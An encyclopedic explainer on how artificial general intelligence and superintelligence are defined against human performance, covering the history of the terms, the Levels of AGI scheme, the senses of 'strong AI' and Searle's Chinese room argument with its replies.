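# How artificial general intelligence and superintelligence are defined relative to human intelligence

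## What do "AGI" and "ASI" mean, and where did the terms come from?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people across a wide range of cognitive, as opposed to physical, tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is artificial intelligence that exceeds people across virtually all cognitive tasks. The usual contrast to both is narrow AI, which performs one task or a small set of tasks, at any level of skill.

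These definitions leave open which people an AGI has to match, on how many tasks, and by how much an ASI has to surpass them. Writers settle these points differently, sometimes within a single document, so two people can agree on every fact about a machine and still disagree about whether it is an AGI. METR's *AGI*, a 2025 briefing by a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives the common meaning of the term as a system that would match or exceed people on the vast majority of cognitive tasks. The rest of the briefing reserves the term for AI that can take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as experts, even on projects that last for months. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, sets a much lower bar for AGI, at roughly the median human on most cognitive tasks. Its bar for ASI is above what large groups of human experts can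 do together.

### Generality and performance

Both terms combine performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, which is the breadth of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) classifies AI systems by performance and generality, which it also calls depth and breadth.

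Performance and generality can vary independently. A pocket calculator multiplies long numbers faster and more reliably than any person but can do nothing outside arithmetic, so its performance is superhuman and its generality close to nil. Large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind most current general-purpose AI, learn to predict text. The first ones wrote clumsily and lost track of what they were saying, but they would attempt a translation, a summary or the answer to a riddle when asked. George Musser uses both examples in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Scientific American, September 2026), and calls the early models barely articulate but general.

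Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google whom Musser interviewed, argues that a machine for predicting the next word can be general even though that is a single task. Unlike a chess program, a system that predicts how an arbitrary passage continues needs to know grammar and a good deal about whatever the passage describes.

The number of tasks a system "can do" depends on how well it must do them, so Musser is nearly, but not entirely, right to describe the level of intelligence as independent of generality. Imagine a hundred tasks, and a system that outperforms half of all adults on eighty of them, nine adults in ten on thirty, and every adult on four. The system is broad by the first standard but about as narrow as a chess program by the last. If p(t) is the system's standing among people on task t, its generality at standard θ is the share of tasks for which p(t) ≥ θ, which can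 never grow as θ rises. An AGI must do a large share of tasks at roughly the level of an ordinary adult. An ASI must do nearly all tasks better than every adult, or on stricter accounts, better than whole groups of experts.

This is why Genewein and colleagues rule out AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Both far exceed people, but each in only one domain. Writers who don't separate the two quantities have more trouble classifying LLMs. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) defines narrow AI as a system that performs a single narrow function at human level or better, and reports that most experts still put ChatGPT in this class, along with Siri and Alexa. ChatGPT fits that definition poorly because it has no single function. In 2023, Morris and colleagues had classified it as "Emerging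 AGI", meaning that it was already general but performed only as well as, or somewhat better than, an unskilled person. Their description is more useful because it identifies performance as what ChatGPT lacked.

Their scheme also has a gap, because it grades performance in fine steps but generality only as narrow or general. A program that plays Go and a program that plays forty different board games would both be narrow, though the second is plainly broader. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose five grades of generality instead. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), these grades depend on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are.

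### What the comparison measures

The definition of intelligence that most of the field works with comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), they collected some seventy definitions from psychology, AI and elsewhere, and found three recurring features. Intelligence belongs to an individual agent that interacts with an environment, it relates to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts when the goal or environment changes. Combining these features, they define intelligence as an agent's ability to "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They doubt that any definition could be objectively the correct one, but recommend theirs as concise and general. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) ranks it among the definitions closest to a consensus among researchers.

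An agent, in this sense, is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them to pursue a goal. In the AI industry, the word now usually means an LLM-based system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks.

That definition doesn't mention people, and even a bee or a thermostat could have a score under it. Calling a machine "human-level" therefore requires measuring it against people, and three terms often come up in such comparisons. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. The human baseline is the group of people a system is compared with, together with the conditions they work under. A percentile is the share of that group that the system outperforms, so a system at the 90th percentile does better than nine in ten of them.

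In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose giving people and machines the same tasks, with the same instructions and access to tools. They would then place the machine within the distribution of human scores on each of ten mental faculties, such as memory, reasoning and attention. Their baseline is a representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school, whereas Morris and colleagues calculate percentiles among skilled adults. The 50th percentile therefore represents a different level of performance in each paper, although both come from Google DeepMind and share several authors.

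### The history of the term

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper that Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, wrote for a conference on molecular nanotechnology in November 1997. The paper is mainly about the arms race that might follow if machines could copy themselves and then build weapons, so that a state could multiply its arsenal in days. Gubrud thought that advanced AI might lead to much the same danger even if the nanotechnology never worked, because factories and armies would no longer be slowed by needing people.

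That concern shaped Gubrud's definition. He meant AI that equals or outdoes the human brain "in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that can serve in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples are running a mine or a factory, piloting an aeroplane, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle. The system must be able to take a person's place, so a machine that still needs a person to fill in for it at some stage doesn't qualify. It need not be conscious or resemble a brain. When Burnell and colleagues quoted the definition in 2026, they left out the words "industrial or military", which removed most of the reason it was about replacement.

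Gubrud also doubted that machines would stay at the human level for long. A computer that could reason like a person would do so without tiring, with immediate access to databases and fast calculation, and its owner could copy it without putting each copy through twenty years of schooling. Reproducing human intelligence would therefore probably mean surpassing human capability. Gubrud even predicted that AI would develop through unexpected forms and bypass human equivalence altogether.

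Hardly anyone in AI research took up the phrase, and a second group came up with it independently a few years later. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel knew would be controversial. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he emailed friends for a better title around 2002, and Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, date the suggestion to 2001 and confirm that Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper. Goertzel did not love the phrase but liked the alternatives less.

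One alternative was "strong AI", which the inventor Ray Kurzweil was using for roughly the same thing. Goertzel objected that the term implied programs like the chess champion Deep Blue were weak, which seemed needlessly insulting, and that philosophers already used it in John Searle's sense, for a claim about whether computers have minds. "General intelligence" also usefully recalled the g factor, the common element that psychologists infer from the fact that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Goertzel admits that the phrase has faults, because no real system will ever be totally general and nobody has a fully clear idea of what intelligence means outside highly abstract mathematics.

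The book, which Springer published in 2007 (Goertzel remembers 2005), defined AGI quite differently from Gubrud. As Burnell and colleagues quote the definition, an AGI has "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", can solve varied complex problems in varied contexts, and can learn to solve problems that it did not know about at its creation. This definition doesn't mention humans, so a system could satisfy it while performing worse than most adults at most things. A superb problem-solver that couldn't learn anything new would not qualify. The field's founders thus used one name for two different ideas, a system that can replace a worker and a system that learns flexibly, and the two still diverge in current arguments.

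For some years the term was used mainly by a small group of researchers who felt slighted by the rest of the field. In the 1990s, during one of AI's recurrent slumps, colleagues took you for "a nutcase" if you talked about building real thinking machines, Goertzel told Musser. Money and prestige went to work on single tasks. In Scientific American's 2024 article *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains the popularity of "AGI" as a reaction to projects such as Deep Blue and an attempt to return to the original goal of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who was also in AI research at the time, remembers the term as a pejorative that divided researchers into those doing meaningful work and those supposedly wasting their time on games. She points out that the work on games later helped the whole field forward.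 AlphaGo came out of that tradition, which gives her view some support.

Companies took up the term in the 2010s. In August 2010 Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg, gave a talk at a San Francisco conference about approaches to building AGI, and hesitated before saying "AGI" aloud, according to a profile on the Society of Petroleum Engineers' website. In 2018 the charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The standard was now paid work instead of Gubrud's operations or Goertzel's contexts, and AGI had to outperform humans rather than match them. Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions also lost their connection with the physical world once it became clear that robots would keep struggling to handle objects, and that AGI came to mean what a person could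 do at a computer with an internet connection.

Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, see a motive in this looseness. They call AGI a vague term whose definitions mostly suit the economic arrangements of those who claim to be building it. They note that Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta was pursuing AGI, said he had no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of it. The term is vague, but it was already vague in 2007, when almost nobody stood to profit from it. A criterion from that year, "a reasonable degree of self-understanding", was no easier to test.

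### Why human level, and how the meaning drifted

Goertzel and the other pioneers expected machines to pass through the human level on the way to ASI, because they saw no reason why people should be the pinnacle of intelligence. "The human level is an arbitrary point," Goertzel told Musser. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects on similar grounds that a definition aimed only at human intelligence cannot be called general, since it leaves out every kind of intelligence that people lack. Burnell and colleagues, by contrast, treat human ability as a key reference point, and a system with all of it as a historic milestone with countless uses.

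Both views can be right. The human level isn't special on a scale of all possible minds, but it matters to an employer or a military general staff because it is where a machine can take over a job. Gubrud chose it for that reason.

The term "AGI" has since come to refer to higher levels of ability. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people now use it to mean what he would call ASI, or something else, such as machine consciousness. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University, equates AGI with superintelligence and defines both as an intellect that greatly exceeds human abilities in all relevant domains. One of the sample definitions in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) sets AGI at the point where AI beats the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) criticizes the interchangeable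 use of AGI, superintelligence and "ultraintelligence", an older word that the philosopher Nick Bostrom replaced with "superintelligence". Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, both said in September 2026 that AGI was here, but neither named a particular definition or test, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observed.

Careless usage probably accounts for some of this drift, but the uneven abilities of current systems have also contributed. These systems are far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. By the time such a system matches the median adult on its worst tasks, it will be far better than people at the rest, so Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many things from the start. A machine that is at human level across the board, which is what "AGI" originally meant,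 may never exist.

### From narrow AI to the theoretical limit

The definitions can still be ordered by capability. Systems that do one thing are near the bottom, and systems like the early LLMs, which attempt nearly everything and do it poorly, are slightly higher. Genewein and colleagues place AGI next, at the level of the median adult on most cognitive tasks. A system as good as human experts in nearly every field would rank higher. No person has ever had that range of expertise, and Genewein and colleagues allow that such a system would arguably already be a form of superintelligence. A system better than any individual at everything ranks above that, and is the top level for Morris and colleagues. A system that outperforms entire research fields would rank higher still.

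*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes a scale of intelligence that runs from the simplest agents, which only react to what is in front of them, to a theoretical ideal agent called AIXI. The scale is the Legg-Hutter score, a mathematical version of the definition of intelligence given above. It measures an agent's average performance over all tasks that a computer could in principle pose, with simpler tasks weighted more. AIXI has the highest possible score, but no computer can run it, and even the most powerful ASI could only approach that score.

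Narrow systems are the hardest to place on a single scale of intelligence. AlphaGo is superhuman at Go, while an early LLM does many tasks poorly. The LLM ranks higher only if breadth counts for more than depth, so a single scale has to set how much each one counts. The Legg-Hutter score does this by giving simple tasks more weight than complex ones, regardless of whether people have ever had a use for them.

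## Is AGI the same thing as strong AI?

AGI is different from strong AI as the philosopher John Searle defined it when he introduced the phrase in 1980. Searle used it for the claim that a computer running the right program has a mind, whereas definitions of AGI and ASI concern what a machine can do. A machine could match people at every cognitive task, and that would not settle whether Searle's claim is true. Other writers have since used "strong AI" for AGI, for ASI and for conscious machines, so people often think the terms are interchangeable.

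### The senses of "strong AI"

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, distinguished two views of what computers could contribute to the study of the mind. On the weak view, which Searle did not dispute, a computer is a useful tool because researchers can test a theory of a mental process more rigorously by writing it as a program. On the strong view, "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind" that literally understands things, and its program explains how people understand them. "Weak AI" and "strong AI" therefore named two opinions rather than two kinds of machine.

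Neither opinion is about how much a computer can do. Searle discussed a program that could answer questions about short stories set in restaurants, and he disputed the claim that it understood them. He also quoted a remark by the computer scientist John McCarthy that machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs. The story program was very narrow and a thermostat is hardly AI, but people were already saying that both had mental states.

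By 2005 Ray Kurzweil was using "strong AI" to mean a level of ability. In a Forbes essay that August, he described it as "machine intelligence with the full range of human intelligence", in contrast to narrow AI (quoted in Treder, *Advanced Human Intelligence*, 2005). He estimated that matching the function of every region of the brain would take about 10 quadrillion calculations a second, a hundred times what IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer could then manage, and that this much computing power would cost $1,000 by around 2020. The remaining requirement was the algorithms, which he expected researchers to work out by scanning the brain, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005). These estimates of when machines will be able to do what people do don't address Searle's question of whether the machines would understand anything, since his argument applies to a program running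 at any speed.

In a third use, strong AI means conscious AI. In *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, an explainer for IBM, Bergmann and Downie (2024) describe strong AI as a system that is itself a conscious mind, and weak AI as a tool for such a mind to use. They note that this definition of strong AI isn't explicitly about performance, and suggest that people conflate it with AGI because they usually take consciousness to be either a prerequisite or a consequence of general intelligence. Morris and colleagues (2023) also identified strong AI with "Systems Possessing Consciousness" in their review of AGI definitions. The phrase has even been used for ASI, as in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, the Marine Corps University article that equates AGI with superintelligence.

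Searle's 1980 definition of strong AI mentions understanding and "other cognitive states", but not consciousness. In 2010 he shifted the emphasis, writing that his Chinese room argument had shown that running a program is not by itself enough for consciousness or intentionality. Intentionality is the philosophers' term for being about something, as a belief that it is raining is about the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that the original argument doesn't directly support this restatement, because someone could hold that a program creates understanding without creating consciousness.

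The meaning of "weak AI" has also changed, and many people now use the term for narrow AI. This use is more misleading than the others because, in Searle's terms, someone who thinks a future ASI will outperform all of humanity but understand nothing believes in weak AI.

### The Chinese room

Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote the restaurant program. In one of Searle's sample stories, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. When asked whether he ate it, people answer no, even though that isn't in the story. Schank's program could give the same answer because the programmers had given it a "script", information about what usually happens in restaurants. Enthusiasts concluded that the machine understood the story.

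Searle proposed to test this by imagining himself doing the computer's job. He knows no Chinese, and he sits in a locked room with a batch of Chinese writing. People outside pass in a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first, and then a third batch, with further rules that tell him which symbols to send back. The rules identify symbols only by their shape. Unknown to Searle, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, and the symbols he sends back answers. Eventually he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers get so good at writing them, that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He also receives stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. The people outside find both sets of answers equally good, although Searle understands the English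 and none of the Chinese.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reduces the argument to three steps:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

In 1984 Searle added a more general argument. He argued that programs are purely syntactic, meaning that they operate on the form of symbols, while minds have semantic contents, meaning that thoughts are about things. Syntax alone is not enough for semantics, which the Chinese room is meant to show, so a program alone is not enough for a mind.

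The philosopher David Chalmers parodied this version of the argument by reasoning that recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. The parody shows that a running program has physical effects that its text lacks. Searle can agree, but he then has to show that these effects are not the kind that produce understanding, and he relies on the Chinese room thought experiment to do so.

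Searle denied only that running a program is sufficient for thinking. He thought that machines can obviously think, since "we are precisely such machines", and he allowed that an artificial brain with neurons enough like ours could think too. He also set no limit on what programs can do. His Chinese room story assumes that the program produces flawless Chinese, and elsewhere in the paper he says that a system could have human capacities in some realm with no intentionality at all, as his desk adding machine does. Someone can therefore accept his whole argument and still expect AGI next year.

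### Three replies and what they leave open

According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the stored symbols and the scratch paper, and it is the whole system, rather than the man, that understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The entire system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know which symbol refers to hamburgers. Searle also objected that if a program with suitable inputs and outputs is enough for understanding, then stomachs understand too, because at some level of description a stomach processes information.

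Memorising the rules doesn't settle who is doing the understanding, however. The philosophers David Cole and Ned Block argue that the result would be more like two persons in one head. Cole observes that Searle's sample questions are all about the man in the restaurant. If a visitor instead asked Searle in Chinese how tall he was, or what he had for breakfast, the answers wouldn't describe him, and his memories and opinions would play no part in producing them. If anyone understands those questions, it is someone other than Searle. Cole therefore seems right that Searle's ignorance of Chinese is no evidence that nothing there understands it. But the only evidence for a second mind is the quality of the answers, and Searle had complained from the start that his critics were assuming that good answers are enough to show understanding.

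Supporters of the robot reply concede that a computer shut in a room can't know what a hamburger is. They would put the computer in a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that it could learn about hamburgers roughly as a child does. Searle pointed out that they had already given up strong AI, because the program now needs causal links with the world in order to understand. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols that reach him come from the camera, and some he sends out move the legs, but he doesn't know this. He has more symbols to shuffle and still doesn't know what they mean.

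Jerry Fodor, another philosopher, objected that this shows only that a man shuffling symbols is the wrong link between a robot and the world, not that every link would fail. He admitted that nobody knew which links were right. Several philosophers have since developed theories on which an inner state means "kiwi" because it has the right causal connection to kiwis, whatever the system is made of. On such a theory, a robot's states could have meaning. Searle doesn't accept these theories, so the disagreement is now about what meaning is in general, not just in robots.

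Defenders of the brain-simulator reply suppose that the program copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain while the speaker reads the story. Anyone who denies that the computer understands would then seem to have to deny that the speaker does. Searle responded by replacing the computer with a man who opens and closes valves in a system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, or junction between neurons. The correct answer comes out at the far end, but neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. Searle concluded that the simulation reproduces the pattern of firing but not the brain's causal powers, the physical and chemical properties that produce understanding, just as a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't leave anyone drenched.

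This is the least convincing of his answers. In the original room, Searle could report that he understood nothing. Nobody can report on behalf of the pipes, so the only case against them is that it seems absurd for pipes to understand Chinese. It might seem equally absurd that brain cells could understand Chinese if we didn't know that they do. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined gradually replacing the cells of someone's brain with chips that have identical inputs and outputs. The person would keep talking exactly as before but, if Searle is right, would eventually stop meaning anything by it. It is hard to say at which chip this would happen, or how the person would notice.

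Searle could still be right that chemistry matters. He called it an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis is possible with something other than chlorophyll. But biologists can measure the output of photosynthesis, whereas Searle didn't say which properties of the brain produce understanding or how to detect understanding in something that isn't a brain.

Searle's argument doesn't depend on how primitive the programs of 1980 were. He said that the details of Schank's program were irrelevant and that any program would do. In 2001 Robert Damper dismissed the thought experiment as useless because a program with such good Chinese was close to science fiction, but LLMs have made that objection obsolete. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* argues that LLMs also fatally undermine Searle's argument. Their fluency can't do that, because Searle assumed a fluent program from the start.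 An LLM would have to differ from the rule book in some way that bears on meaning. It might, if a state can get its meaning from its connections with other states, as "kiwi" might from "bird" and "flightless", but Searle would reject that theory too. Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, finds people still divided along the old lines. Some infer that LLMs think because they can pass for human, while others accept that they can pass but deny that they think.

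### Ability with and without a mind

Definitions of AGI concern what a machine can do, whereas the dispute over the Chinese room is about whether a machine that behaves as if it understands actually does.

| | Has a mind | Has no mind |
|---|---|---|
| Matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks | An AGI that understands what it is doing | An AGI that works like the Chinese room, with rules for every other cognitive task as well |
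| Falls well short of people | A robot with the consciousness, desires and beliefs of a dog, and no language | An adding machine |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the robot dog, or something close to it, as an example that people who separate understanding from consciousness might accept. None of the four descriptions contradicts itself, so a machine's abilities and its having a mind are logically independent. Nobody can deduce from a machine's abilities alone that it has a mind, or from its having a mind that it is good at mathematics. Logical independence doesn't show that engineers could build all four.

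An AGI with a mind wouldn't necessarily prove strong AI true either. Strong AI claims that the right program is enough to produce a mind on any hardware, including a person following written rules. If the machine's understanding came from the chemistry of its artificial neurons, Searle would be right that the program alone isn't enough.

Moving from AGI to ASI raises the bar for ability and leaves the columns where they are. Imagine that the rules in the room produce better physics than any physicist can. The man following them could be as ignorant of physics as he is of Chinese, and philosophers would have the same argument about whether the system understood it. An ASI therefore need not be strong AI in Searle's sense. It also works the other way round: Bergmann and Downie describe a conscious machine with the intelligence of an unremarkable person as both AGI and strong AI, but not ASI.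 (The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge's "strong superhumanity", an intelligence that is more than a speeded-up human mind, is a different idea again.)

### Why Morris and colleagues leave consciousness out

Morris and colleagues propose six principles for defining AGI. The first, "Capabilities, not Processes", is that a definition should specify what a system can accomplish, not how. An AGI then need not think or understand as people do, or have consciousness (which they describe as subjective awareness) or sentience (the ability to have feelings). "Process" is an odd word for consciousness, but they seem to mean anything about a system other than what it can do. They apply the same principle to Mark Gubrud's requirement that an AGI rival the brain in complexity, pointing out that the design behind LLMs succeeded without learning as humans do.

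In 1950, the computing pioneer Alan Turing proposed that a machine should count as intelligent if it could pass for a person in a text conversation. "Levels of AGI" rejects this test because the test often shows how easy people are to fool. But the paper agrees with Turing that whether a machine can think is a separate question from what it can do, and it considers what a machine can do easier to measure and more important for judging the machine's effects.

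Morris and colleagues' other reason is that scientists had no agreed method for determining whether a machine is conscious, so nobody could have applied a definition that required it. They last revised that passage in June 2024. Bergmann and Downie, whose explainer IBM updated in July 2026, still report no scientific consensus on what understanding is or whether a program can have it. A company's explainer is weak evidence about the state of research, but if people still disagree about what understanding is, they are unlikely to have agreed on a test for it.

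Asking a machine whether it understands doesn't settle the question. In 2024 ChatGPT told a questioner that it understood English words. When then asked about Searle, it agreed that his argument applied to it and that it "doesn't truly understand meaning in the human sense". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which reports these answers, remarks that the system failed to notice the inconsistency. Human writing contains both opinions, so a system trained on it could produce either one whether or not it understood anything. Behaviour in general has the same weakness as evidence. Searle admitted that it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit a robot with a mind if it acted just like a person, but only until we found out that it was running a program.

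Morris and colleagues leave consciousness out of their definition of AGI, but they do require metacognitive abilities that can sound like self-awareness, such as learning new tasks and knowing when to ask a person for help. These count as capabilities because an examiner can check for them by watching what the system does. In a footnote, they allow that research into the internal workings of neural networks may one day make it possible to measure processes, and that future definitions might include such measures.

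### Could general ability require a mind?

Some researchers tie AGI to consciousness or self-awareness, and Bergmann and Downie call the question unsettled. The best argument for the link is that Searle assumed a rule book that nobody had written and perhaps nobody could write. His Berkeley colleague Hubert Dreyfus had argued since 1965 that formal rules can't capture key features of human mental life, such as the unspoken background people rely on to make sense of a situation. Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist who has defended Searle against the systems reply, doubts that a machine could sustain an unrestricted conversation without the sensory, motor and other capacities that people use. Understanding Chinese may be inseparable from the rest of a person's mental competence, in which case an AGI without a mind would be impossible to build, even though it is easy to describe.

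Evolution lends this some support. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, predators and mates could not have told a conscious person from an unconscious one who behaved identically. So if consciousness evolved because it was useful, it must have affected what our ancestors could do. But that would only explain how brains got their general ability, and machines might acquire it in another way.

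LLMs count against the part of the argument that says language depends on having a body. They learned to converse, write essays and pass professional examinations largely from text, which few people who held that view would have predicted. They don't count against the claim that ability requires understanding, because anyone who believes it can reply that LLMs understand. Kurzweil has made a similar point about the Chinese room, saying that a system with the apparent capacity to understand Chinese "would have to, indeed, understand Chinese". As long as there is no agreed test for minds, nobody can show that a capable machine lacks one, so no example can refute the claim.

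AGI can be defined without settling whether general ability requires a conscious mind. If it does, every AGI will have one, so a definition based only on capabilities will cover the same machines as one that also requires consciousness. If it doesn't, requiring consciousness would exclude some machines that can do everything people can, and nobody could tell which ones.

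## Which people and which tasks set the bar for AGI?

The leading definitions of AGI differ on both the people and the tasks used for comparison. Some compare an AI system with a typical adult, others with people trained in each skill or with the best professionals in the world. The tasks range from whatever most people can do in their heads to most paid work. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or what conditions they work under. Most definitions also use a term such as "most" or "virtually all" instead of specifying how many of the tasks a system has to pass.

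Older proposals avoided these questions by naming a single achievement. *What is AGI?* (2013), an explainer from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes two. In Goertzel's "robot college student test", a robot enrols at a university, takes classes as people do and earns a degree. Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, wanted to replace Turing's conversation test with an "employment test" based on the jobs people do. Universities and employers already set standards for people, so these tests come with a human baseline. However, one degree covers few tasks, and a system could earn it without being able to do much else.

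The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suggested five tasks for judging AGI: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a 10,000-line program without bugs, and translating mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbols. Most adults can do the first three and almost none can do the last two, so the list mixes an ordinary person's abilities with a specialist's. Morris and colleagues object that passing all five wouldn't show that a system is an AGI, though failing some might show that it isn't. They also note that the cooking task needs a robot, which most definitions of AGI don't require.

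### Skilled adults, one task at a time

Morris and colleagues' scheme has five levels of performance, plus a level for no AI, and applies them to both narrow and general systems. Its examples are from 2023 and are now outdated.

| Level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software, compilers | People working through a computer, as on Amazon Mechanical Turk |
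| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs such as SHRDLU | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant, IBM's Watson; the best LLMs on some tasks, such as short essays | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly; the image generators Imagen and DALL-E 2 | None yet |
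| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, the chess program Stockfish | None yet; this level is ASI |

From Competent upwards, the percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question. For example, Morris and colleagues would judge a system's English writing only against people who are literate and fluent in English. This makes the bar higher than "50th percentile" suggests. If one adult in a hundred plays chess seriously, and every serious player is better than everyone else, a system at the 50th percentile of serious players is better than 99.5% of all adults. More generally, if a share *s* of adults have a skill and the system outperforms a share *q* of them, it outperforms 1 − *s*(1 − *q*) of all adults. A Competent AGI must reach the skilled median on most cognitive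 tasks, including many that few people ever learn. Nobody has that range, so "Competent" is well above the level of an ordinary person.

Morris and colleagues don't always keep to this standard. The Expert level is supposed to mean outperforming nine in ten of the people who have the skill, but they rate DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw, and most people can't draw well. They add that DALL-E 2 might be only Competent in practice, because most users found it hard to write instructions that got the best results. A system's level therefore depends on who uses it as well as on the people it is compared with.

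They don't list the tasks either. They want tasks that people value in real life, even if these are harder to score than the usual benchmarks, and they would keep adding new ones because nobody could list everything a general intelligence can do. They also don't say what share of the tasks a system must pass. They expect it to be very high but below 100%, since individual people's abilities are uneven too and they still count as generally intelligent.

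This leaves a contradiction in how they would apply the scheme. They would accept that a system has reached a level "for practical purposes" once it passes most of the tasks, but they also say that testers can show a system is not an AGI at that level just by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't do adequately. A system that passes 95 of 100 tasks and fails five that most people find easy meets both conditions. Presumably they would call it an AGI if the five failures were obscure and not if they were important, but the scheme includes no way to judge which they are.

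### Where other definitions fall on these levels

One purpose of the levels is to let several definitions coexist. Morris and colleagues place the definition used by Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig at Emerging, the lowest level. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in 2023 that ChatGPT and its competitors had achieved the most important parts of AGI. They admitted that these models invented court cases and made simple mistakes in arithmetic. But they considered generality the essential property, and they thought a model had enough of it if it could discuss almost any topic, in many languages, and pick up a new task from a few examples. Morris and colleagues reply that if a model can write code or do mathematics but isn't reliably correct, its generality isn't yet worth much. That seems a fair point about usefulness,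 though it doesn't show that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig misused the word "general".

Morris and colleagues place Shane Legg's definition of AGI, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do, at the Competent level, which they call the best catch-all for existing definitions. They also place two others there. The roboticist Murray Shanahan defines AGI as AI that can learn as broad a range of tasks as a person can. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed testing whether an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months.

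Morris and colleagues' definition matches Legg's only loosely, because Legg counts just the tasks that people can typically do. Most people can't translate Finnish, so a system that couldn't either might still be an AGI by Legg's definition. Morris and colleagues would treat translating Finnish like any other cognitive task and compare the system with people who know the language.

Legg has since distinguished minimal AGI from full AGI. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform, while full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies. Legg also proposes a two-part test. The system first has to pass a suite of typical human tasks. Teams of people with access to every detail of the system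 then spend months looking for a typical human task that it fails, and if they find none, it has reached AGI. This is more practical than requiring a percentage of tasks, because nobody has to list all the tasks beforehand. But the result depends on how good the searchers are, and a system that has done useful work for years could still fail because of one odd gap.

On social media, Legg described AGI as "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks", again meaning the tasks that people can typically do. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, Marcus objects that this subtly redefines the term and is not quite how he and Legg had publicly discussed it the year before. But Legg's wording is close to the earlier definition that Morris and colleagues attribute to him, so it departs more from that discussion than from his earlier definition.

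Some writers set the bar much higher. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats AGI as a family of related concepts, including "Top human-Expert Dominating AI", a system at least as good as the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. In Morris and colleagues' terms, such a system would be Virtuoso or above. The review also attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive to differences in definition.

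### OpenAI's charter and paid work

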